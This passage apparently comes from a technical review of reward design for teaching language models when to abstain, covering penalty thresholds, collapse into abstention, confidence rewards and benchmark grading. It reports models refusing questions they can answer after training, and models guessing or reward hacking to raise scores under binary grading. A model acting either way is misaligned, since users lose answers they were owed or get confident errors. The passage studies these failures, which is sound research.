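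A simpler approach worked better in the same study. The researchers left the original model unchanged and trained a separate copy to judge whether an answer was right. The system showed an answer only if the estimated probability that it was right exceeded the threshold. The table gives averages over the two test thresholds. Scores are calculated as in the reward, so always abstaining scores 0.

| Method | TriviaQA: score | Answered | Wrong among answered | NQ-Open: score |
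|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the matching reward | 0.009 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −0.023 |
| Original model's own confidence, recalibrated | 0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −0.031 |
| Separate judge | 0.043 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −0.012 |

On TriviaQA, the judge outperformed the original model's confidence for every seed. Its advantage over reinforcement learning is harder to interpret, because the judge learned from 2,000 questions while the reinforcement learning runs used 504. On NQ-Open, a second set of factual questions, every method did worse than refusing every question.

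Earlier experiments by the same researchers found a large benefit from penalising errors at all. Three models trained with a threshold reward scored between 0.13 and 0.45 higher on two question sets than the same models trained with the binary reward. It is uncertain whether training can place the threshold accurately.

### Why a model can stop answering altogether

A model can also miss its optimum by abandoning answers that it should keep. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* analyses how this happens under the table of 1, 0 and −λ. Let $v$ be the log-odds of answering and $v_0$ its starting value, so the model answers with probability $\sigma(v) = 1/(1+e^{-v})$. Let $m = (1+\lambda)q - \lambda$ be the average reward for answering. The gradient of the reward and the KL penalty together is

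$$\sigma(v)\,(1-\sigma(v))\,\left[m - \beta(v - v_0)\right].$$

The factor in front is 0.25 when the model answers 50% of the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, and about 0.0001 at 0.01%. It multiplies both the reward and the pull back towards the starting model, so a model that has nearly stopped answering gets almost no push from either to start again.

This alone does no harm if each prompt has its own $v$, because $m$ is positive wherever answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining, so $v$ rises from the start. Shared parameters can cause problems. Suppose half the prompts have *q* = 0.9 and half have *q* = 0.2, and λ is 4.5, which gives a threshold of 0.82. The average reward for answering is 0.45 on the high-*q* prompts and −3.4 on the low-*q* ones. If the model begins by answering nearly everything, the low-*q* prompts push the shared parameters towards abstention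 about eight times as hard as the high-*q* prompts push them towards answering. The model may then stop answering both kinds before it learns to tell them apart.

The KL penalty can't rule this out, because the penalty for moving to total abstention is limited. For a model that starts by answering 90% of the time, the divergence is ln(1/0.1), or about 2.3, which reduces the reward by only 0.023 at $\beta$ = 0.01. In the example, answering everything loses about 1.5 of reward per prompt. A penalty on the divergence in the opposite direction would grow without limit as the answering probability approached 0, but that direction isn't normally used.

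The theorem has three main conditions: answering everything must lose reward on average, the prompts must share a bounded signal that controls whether the model answers, and abstention must be an action the model chooses during training. Under these and some technical conditions, the average reward rises towards 0, and its distance from 0 shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is training time. A designer who watches only the reward curve therefore sees steady improvement while the model abstains more and more.

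Group normalisation adds a second error. Once answers are rare, a group of *G* responses usually contains at most one answer. That answer's advantage is $\sqrt{G-1}$ if it is right and $-\sqrt{G-1}$ if it is wrong, because normalisation cancels the size of the gap between two reward values. The average push on answering is then proportional to $2q-1$ whatever λ is, so the effective penalty is 1 and the effective threshold is 0.5. At λ = 4.5, training would encourage answers on rarely answered prompts with *q* between 0.5 and 0.82, where the reward table makes abstaining optimal. The researchers confirmed this on real questions by training a small decision rule on a frozen model. When answers were rare, penalties of 1, 4 and 9 produced the same push.

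DAPO discards groups whose responses all get the same reward, since they are uninformative, and samples replacements. This doesn't help with the collapse, because the reward's average contribution to the gradient per generated response stays the same.

The main experiment used the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. The researchers mixed questions it could usually answer with questions it usually couldn't, in proportions that made answering everything unprofitable. The model had to begin each response with a token for either answering or refusing, so they could read its probability of answering exactly. They didn't divide the advantages by the standard deviation, which rules out normalisation as the cause.

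On 500 held-out questions of the easier kind, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten updates for all three seeds. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. When forced to answer, the same models still got 94% to 97% of these questions right, so they had kept the knowledge. In a control, the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions and kept everything else, including the KL penalty. The median stayed at 1.000 for every seed, which is good evidence that the reward signal from the hard questions made the models stop answering the easier ones.

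A 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps, but it recovered between steps 6,300 and 7,900. By the end, its median probability of answering the easier questions was 1.0 and the mean was 0.65. This was a single run, so it doesn't establish how often models recover.

### Training the confidence and applying the threshold later

The proposed repair removes abstention from training. The model answers every question and also reports a confidence *c*, and the system applies a threshold to the report only when it is in use. The reward is

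$$\alpha \times (1 \text{ if right, } 0 \text{ if wrong}) + 1 - (\text{outcome} - c)^2,$$

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is the RLCR reward with a constant added and an adjustable weight on correctness. Since the model always answers, no vanishing probability of answering multiplies the gradient.

The recommended $\alpha$ in the analysis is above 1, while RLCR uses exactly 1. Under RLCR, an honest model receives an average reward of $q^2$, apart from the constant. The slope of $q^2$ is $2q$, so a model that is almost never right gains almost no reward from a small improvement. With a weight of $\alpha$, the slope is $\alpha - 1 + 2q$, which is still positive at $q = 0$ if $\alpha$ is above 1.

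With $\alpha$ = 2 and the same mixture of questions, the share of questions the 1.5-billion-parameter model would answer in use rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The collapsed model had moved in the opposite direction. The single 7-billion-parameter run reached 98% and 94% on the same two measures. In these experiments, the confidence came from a simple linear function of the model's internal state. They did not test whether the repair works as well when the model writes its confidence as text, although the RLCR experiments, which used written confidence, are encouraging.

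### A race between improving and giving up

The collapse analysis mostly treats *q* as fixed, but training also makes a model more accurate. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) study what happens when accuracy and policy change together. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K for 100 steps. Before training, 70.1% of its answers were right, so answering and abstaining would earn the same average reward at a wrong-answer penalty of 0.701/0.299 = 2.34. They chose penalties above and below that value.

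| Penalty λ | Multiple of 2.34 | Threshold | Runs | Abstained on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 2 | 1% and 3% |
| 1.88 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 1 | 3% |
| 2.93 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 6% |
| 9.38 | 4 | 0.90 | 2 | 99% or more |

The model abstained on 2% of these problems before training. At the highest penalty, it refused even problems it had solved eight times out of eight. At the lower penalties, it still answered most problems on which its success rate was below the threshold. Under Chow's rule, a model would decide whether to answer each problem separately, but these models mostly answered all the problems or none of them.

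In the run at 2.93, answering lost reward on average at the start, yet the model still answered 94% of problems at the end. Its accuracy on the problems it answered passed the required 75% within 40 steps. Part of such a rise could come from skipping hard problems, but the runs at 0.59 rarely skipped any, and their accuracy also rose, to 79%. At the highest penalty, accuracy reached only 77% to 80%, and the model stopped answering before it could approach the required 90%. A model that loses reward on average at the start may therefore stop answering, but it can avoid this if its accuracy improves quickly enough.

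Bottman and Oblomkov tested the role of improvement more directly in a logic task. The model could claim without proof that a statement was derivable, which always earned a reward, or argue that it wasn't, which earned a reward only if a checker accepted the argument. They compared this with a lottery that rewarded such arguments at random, at the model's starting success rate. The two rewards had the same expected value at the start, so a calculation based only on the starting model gives the same result for both. In nine matched pairs of runs where the unproved claim earned more at first, all nine models under the lottery stopped making arguments. Under the checker, five of the nine kept making them, and two ended in between.

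The race suggests starting with a generous reward for the harder behaviour and reducing it once the model has improved. On the harder version of the logic task, three runs that followed this schedule ended with 78% to 82% of the desired verdicts, compared with 20% to 47% for three runs that had the stricter reward from the start. For abstention, the equivalent would be to start with a small penalty for errors and raise it later, but Bottman and Oblomkov didn't test that.

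They also calculated how dividing by the standard deviation would affect the logic task. The two choices would balance when the ratio of their average payoffs was 0.77, instead of the expected 1. The shift depends on the group size and on how success rates vary between prompts. They did not train a model this way to test the prediction.

### When refusing everything is what the table asks for

A model that abstains on everything may also have learned the policy that its reward makes optimal. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *UCPO*, trained 8-billion-parameter models with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 for expressing uncertainty. When the reward for uncertainty was 0.5 or 0.8, Llama 3.1 ended up expressing uncertainty on every mathematics problem in its training set. Qwen3, which is much better at mathematics, almost never did.

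Zeng and colleagues attribute both results to a bias in GRPO's advantages. They show that an uncertain response gets a negative advantage when

$$P_r > \frac{r_u}{1-r_u}\,P_w,$$

where $P_r$ and $P_w$ are the shares of right and wrong answers in the group and $r_u$ is the value for uncertainty. But this can be rearranged to say that the share of right answers among all answers exceeds $r_u$. That is the ordinary answering threshold for this table. Answering does earn more than expressing uncertainty there, so a negative advantage is what a reward-maximiser should receive.

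Their account of hard problems has a similar weakness. They say that reward hacking begins when the total advantage of the uncertain responses exceeds that of the right answers. Right answers always have a positive advantage in a mixed group, so this can happen only if the uncertain responses have one too. That requires a success rate below $r_u$, where expressing uncertainty is optimal under the table. Llama solved about 19% of the test problems before training, so with $r_u$ = 0.5, refusing most of them was close to the best it could do. The designers wanted a different policy, but a fixed value of 0.5 didn't make it optimal. Learning may still suffer, as in the race, because a model that stops attempting problems can't get better at them.

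UCPO changes the objective to prevent this. It normalises the right and wrong answers separately, then sets the advantage of an uncertain response to a multiple $\gamma$ of the advantage of a right answer:

$$\gamma = \frac{P_w}{P_u+P_w}(1-P_u) - \frac{P_r}{P_r+P_w}P_u,$$

where $P_u$ is the share of uncertain responses. In a group with six right answers, one wrong and one uncertain, $\gamma$ is about 0.33, so the update encourages uncertainty although 86% of the answers are right. With three right, one wrong and four uncertain, $\gamma$ is about −0.28 and the update discourages it. The method therefore tends towards a mixture of answers and refusals on the same prompt. Chow's rule would call for one or the other.

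The mixture avoided total refusal. On mathematics, Llama trained with UCPO expressed uncertainty on 39% of problems and was right on 28.5% of those it answered, compared with 20.1% under ordinary GRPO. If expressing uncertainty were really worth 0.5, this model would earn about 0.39 × 0.5 + 0.61 × 0.285 = 0.37 per problem, less than the 0.5 for always refusing. UCPO is therefore an improvement only if the designer values attempts more highly than the rewards in that table imply.

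### Where the studies agree and where the evidence is thin

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* and He et al. both show that dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of a penalty's size in groups with only two distinct rewards. This follows from algebra, so it holds for any model. How much this matters depends on how often groups contain all three outcomes, and the RLEC ablation is the best evidence that it can decide the result.

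Leaving out the division isn't enough, because the collapses on TriviaQA and GSM8K happened without it. Terven and colleagues also left it out, and their models barely responded to the threshold. RLEC did respond, but it used about 60 times as many questions and went through them five times, with larger penalties early in training. The larger penalties seem to matter, because RLEC's abstention rates for different targets also nearly overlapped when *b* was fixed at 1, which gives the reward that Terven and colleagues used. Neither study varied the amount of training data on its own, so the effect of more data is unclear.

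The GSM8K runs also support the collapse analysis's claim that a model doesn't learn a separate threshold for each prompt. A large penalty made the model stop answering even problems that it had always solved, just as training on hard factual questions made a model stop answering easy ones. Both results come from 1.5-billion-parameter models, and the GSM8K study has only one or two seeds for each penalty. The factual questions were also mixed on purpose so that answering everything would lose. A larger model that can recognise its weak areas before training might separate the prompts sooner, but the 7-billion-parameter model already refused about half of the answerable questions when offered the option, and it still collapsed.

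## Which objective should the reward preserve?

A potential-based term preserves the optimal policy of whatever reward the designer adds it to, even when that policy is not the one they want. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that a score of 1 for a correct response and 0 for anything else has this problem, because it makes guessing the best response whenever a model is unsure.

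### Why binary grading rewards guessing

Their argument is about tests. A binary grader gives every response 0 or 1, and gives every abstention 0. The test-taker doesn't know which responses the grader accepts, so it assigns a probability to each possibility. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never among the best responses, whatever those probabilities are. Each possible grader accepts at least one response, so some response has a chance of earning 1, while an abstention is certain to earn 0. (Questions with no correct answer fall outside this proof.)

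Under the same rule, if two models know the same facts and only one guesses when unsure, the guesser scores higher. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost all of them and gets more than three quarters wrong. Its accuracy is still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which abstains more and makes far fewer errors. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that the 2025 paper examined use binary grading and give no credit for "I don't know".

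In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about this work, Vempala applies the argument to the training that follows a model's initial training on text. Experiments by Wei and colleagues support this, since training with a binary reward almost eliminated abstention. But the argument explains only why guessing persists. Kalai and colleagues trace the errors themselves to the initial training, which can't teach a model facts that follow no pattern and rarely appear in the data, such as most people's birthdays.

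### Invariant relative to which reward?

If a designer adds a correctly built potential to the sparse reward, guessing on a question with *q* = 0.3 is still better than abstaining. The potential may speed up learning, but the model still learns to guess.

Policy invariance is a relation between two rewards, so a reward table can be judged invariant only against a named base reward. Relative to the sparse reward, a penalty of −1 for errors changes the optimal policy. But a designer can also take the whole three-value table as the base reward and add potential-based shaping to it. The shaping then preserves abstention below *q* = 0.5, just as it would have preserved guessing under the sparse reward.

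If the designer wants the model to abstain when it is unsure, the category reward has to change the sparse optimum, and the designer has to justify the reward's values separately. Setting λ = 4 means treating one error as doing as much harm as four correct answers do good. Smooth training at λ = 1 is not evidence that 1 is the right value, because the model will learn to aim for a threshold of 0.5 however much errors harm its users.

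A ranking of outcomes doesn't determine their values. According to Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI's guidance for its models only ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. If a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, this ranking allows an abstention to have any value in between, and that value is the threshold. The ranking does rule out the sparse reward, which gives no answer and a wrong answer the same value.

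The harm an error does also depends on the situation. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing an elevator's capacity limit. They consider it impractical to work out the true harm of errors for every application and group of users, so they propose stating the scoring rule in the question itself. A question might include the rule that a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0.75 and an error 0, so the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. One model can then be the best at every threshold. Without a stated threshold, no model can be best for everyone unless it is always right, because a cautious user and a user who wants a best guess need different behaviour.

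### When correctness is the goal

Sometimes the sparse reward does describe the goal. Suppose a model writes mathematical proofs and a program checks each one, so a wrong proof wastes only computing time. If each attempt at a theorem succeeds with probability 0.02, 100 independent attempts produce a valid proof with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. But a model trained with the three-value reward should abstain on this theorem every time. For a designer who wants valid proofs, the penalty for errors is a misspecification, meaning that the reward encodes a different objective from the intended one.

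In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) propose that any reinforcement learning system that uses feedback from a language model should either turn the feedback into a potential or explicitly justify doing something else. A designer who adds feedback to speed up learning should use the potential. A designer who wants abstention can justify a different choice by pointing to the consequences of an error.

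In Hounwanou and colleagues' system, a language model divides a task into subgoals and scores the agent's progress on the current one from 0 to 1. The potential is a multiple of that score. They claim that wrong scores can slow learning but can't change the best policy. They don't claim that the system outperforms others.

The claim is too strong for the formula they give, which uses the old subgoal $g$ for both states:

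$$\gamma\Phi(s',g) - \Phi(s,g).$$

When the agent completes a subgoal, the reward adds the new state's potential under the old subgoal, but the next step subtracts that state's potential under the new one, so the two don't cancel. If the score for "open the door" is 1 when the door opens and the score for "reach the counter" starts at 0.2, the agent keeps 0.8 before discounting, which is the landmark bonus again. Using the new subgoal when adding the potential would fix this.

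Hounwanou and colleagues also checked the claim numerically on a problem with three states and a single subgoal. Potentials 10 to 20 times the size of the base reward left the best policy unchanged. But the check seems to omit Grześ's correction for the end of an episode, which sets the terminal potential to zero. With a potential of 1 everywhere, the best policy's value changes from 0.90 to 0.71, whereas with the correction it would be −0.10. The best policy stayed the same only because of the potentials they chose. A potential of −10 on the terminal state alone would make finishing worth 0.9 − 8.1 = −7.2, less than the −1 for staying at the start forever. The recommendation is still sensible, but a designer who follows it has to check that the potentials cancel.

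### The designer's goal and the learner's reward

So far, the designer has looked for a reward whose best policy is the behaviour they want. That is the right test for a learner that always finds the best policy, but real learners often don't. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), a theoretical paper on when rewards can express goals, credits Singh and colleagues (2009) with distinguishing the "designer", who has the goal, from the "agent", which receives the reward. It adds that the designer may observe more than the agent. In question answering, for example, the designer has a reference answer that the model lacks.

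Singh, Lewis, Barto and Sorg developed this distinction into what they called the optimal reward problem. Let $G$ measure how well a behaviour serves the designer's goal, and let $\pi_{A,R}$ be the behaviour that learner $A$ produces when it receives reward $R$. The designer looks for

$$R^* = \arg\max_R\, G(\pi_{A,R}).$$

If the learner always finds the best policy, no reward works better than the goal itself. For a limited learner, a different reward may produce better behaviour, as the title of *Internal rewards mitigate agent boundedness* suggests (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010, cited in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, 2023). According to *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards* (2022), the early work also showed that intuition alone isn't always enough to find a good reward.

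*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) gives an example of a reward that is useful for learning but would be a poor statement of the goal. Suppose a learner starts by choosing among four actions at random. The designer gives the worst action the lowest possible reward and the other three the highest, so the learner drops the worst one. The designer then does the same with the second-worst, and after three rounds only the best action is left. The first reward rates a bad action as highly as the best one, so if the designer never updated it, further training would not lead the learner to the best action.

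Rewards with the same optimal policy can differ in how quickly agents learn from them. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, 2022) recommends rewards that leave a large gap between the best action and the others and don't require the agent to look far ahead. In small test environments, agents learned faster with rewards chosen this way.

Two results from earlier sections fit this distinction. Murphy and Saenz's medical model did better on the base reward when it trained with an extra credit that wasn't policy-invariant. Yang's physics model did worse with a graded reward that probably preserved the sparse reward's optimum. Policy invariance is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a good trained model. It still protects the designer if the learner improves, because a stronger learner may find where a non-invariant reward differs from the goal.

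### Four designs compared

| Design | What it makes optimal | What the designer has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Potentials on unfinished responses | The sparse optimum, including guessing | Correctness is the goal, and training can credit individual steps |
| Category bonus that fades to zero | The sparse optimum once the bonus is gone | Correctness is the goal, and useful habits outlast the bonus |
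| Permanent category reward | Answering when *q* is above the table's threshold | The table reflects the cost of errors, and training can reach the threshold |
| Reward for accurate confidence, with a threshold applied in use | An honest confidence report with each answer | Confidence stays accurate on users' questions |

The fading bonus resembles the policy invariant explicit shaping of Behboudian and colleagues, which overcame bad advice in their four-square grid. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues point out in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) that the method preserves the optimum by removing the added reward for part of training. The designer therefore has to keep the bonus long enough for it to help, but remove it early enough for the agent to unlearn any bad habits.

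That balance can be hard to find. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* tested fading on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which points are rare. The agent received a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, and the bonus fell steadily to zero by the middle of training. The agent did well at first, but its score dropped sharply as the bonus approached zero and never recovered. Over 20 runs, its final score was lower than that of an agent that kept the full bonus, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.059).

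GRPO creates another difficulty for a fading category bonus. When a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the bonus for abstaining. In such groups the bonus would keep its full effect until it reached exactly zero, when the effect would vanish at once. Leaving out the division would avoid this.

A bonus can also fade towards a different reward table, as when a trainer starts with a small penalty for errors and raises it to λ = 4. The final objective is then the table with λ = 4, so a trainer who wants abstention can use fading in this way.

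### Methods that keep the bonus and the optimum

Forbes and colleagues' method lets the agent collect bonuses during an episode and subtracts them all on the last step. A category bonus comes on the last step, so the subtraction would cancel it completely. With this method, the agent never scored a point in Montezuma's Revenge. With discounting, the final deduction has to be large enough to cancel bonuses from much earlier. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a bonus of 1 on the first of 1,000 steps requires a deduction of about 23,000 at the end.

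The action-dependent method, called ADOPS, instead changes a bonus only when it would alter which actions are best. Suppose two actions are worth 5 and 3 under the base reward. If the second has a bonus of 1, its total is 4, and ADOPS leaves the bonus unchanged. If the bonus is 4, ADOPS reduces it to just under 2 so that the first action stays best. The total bonus can therefore depend on the agent's actions, which a potential-based term doesn't allow.

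This ideal version requires the values of the best policy. The practical version uses estimates for the current policy, and its proof assumes that training never settles on a policy if changing its action in one state would clearly improve it. In Montezuma's Revenge, all three versions of ADOPS beat the fading bonus. One version, which introduced the correction gradually, also beat the uncorrected bonus (*p* = 0.038), but this is modest evidence given how many methods the researchers compared.

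ADOPS would be counterproductive for a designer who wants abstention. On the question with *q* = 0.3, it would cap the reward for abstaining just below 0.3, so guessing would remain optimal. It's a better way to preserve the base objective, but it doesn't help decide what that objective should be.

### Does a model that abstains more follow the stated cost?

A permanent category reward and a confidence reward can both lead to sensible abstention, but they train different abilities. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, tested 14 models with 3,000 questions about topics such as invented entities and very obscure facts. Models that abstained more often weren't reliably better at judging the answers they gave, although 14 models are too few to rule out a connection.

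A higher abstention rate also doesn't show that a model is weighing the cost of errors. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested this with the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed. Moon used 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from three stages of training. The prompt told the model to abstain if its probability of being correct was below a stated threshold. In some runs, Moon added a line telling it to reply only with its answer or "I abstain". The table gives average abstention rates on 500 factual questions.

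| Threshold in the prompt | Without the added line | With the added line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 93% |
| 0.75 | 20% | 91% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 92% |

The added line had a very large effect, but changing the threshold had almost none. Without the line, models abstained slightly less at a threshold of 0.9 than at 0.5, the opposite of what the rule requires. If its beliefs stay the same, a model that follows the rule also can't decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a higher one. Models violated this condition on an average of 13.5% of the questions.

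With the line, abstention was already 93% at the lowest threshold, so it had little room to rise. Moon acknowledges that a model would behave this way if it thought nearly all its answers were less than 50% likely to be right. But four other models abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the line, and raising the threshold increased their abstention by at most 3.4 percentage points.

Moon then showed the models their own answers, told them the probability that each was correct, and asked whether to give that answer, so they no longer had to estimate their own accuracy. They scored an average of 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly. Two larger models did respond to a stated probability, but their decisions about their own answers still changed little with the threshold.

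Larger models may do better. Moon reports that four leading models in the 2026 study by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored lower than they would have by always abstaining.

Fine-tuning on example decisions gave mixed results. Moon trained the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 to answer or abstain at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. At 0.75 it answered 1%, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised that to more than 90%. A version trained on four thresholds answered less as the threshold rose, but the same sentence still made it answer almost everything. A designer who looked only at the abstention rate would have missed these failures.

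Moon also applied the threshold outside the model. He asked each of the 12 models whether its own answer was correct, used questions with known answers to convert the response into a probability, and showed the answer only if that probability was above the threshold. The share of questions answered fell from 46% at a threshold of 0.5 to 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. The method guarantees this drop, so the more important test is whether it shows the right answers. It scored clearly higher than the prompt with the added line at 0.5, but at 0.75 the difference was too small to tell which was better.

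Its accuracy also depended on the questions used for the conversion. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, which asks about more obscure subjects, the system answered 29% of questions at a threshold of 0.75 and scored lower than it would have by always abstaining. Training the model to state its confidence more accurately was no more dependable. On OLMo 3, two of three training runs produced a model that stated 29% confidence for almost every answer. In a single run on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, applying a threshold of 0.75 to the stated confidence scored higher than always abstaining. A designer who plans to use the threshold therefore needs to test the confidence reports on questions like those users will ask.
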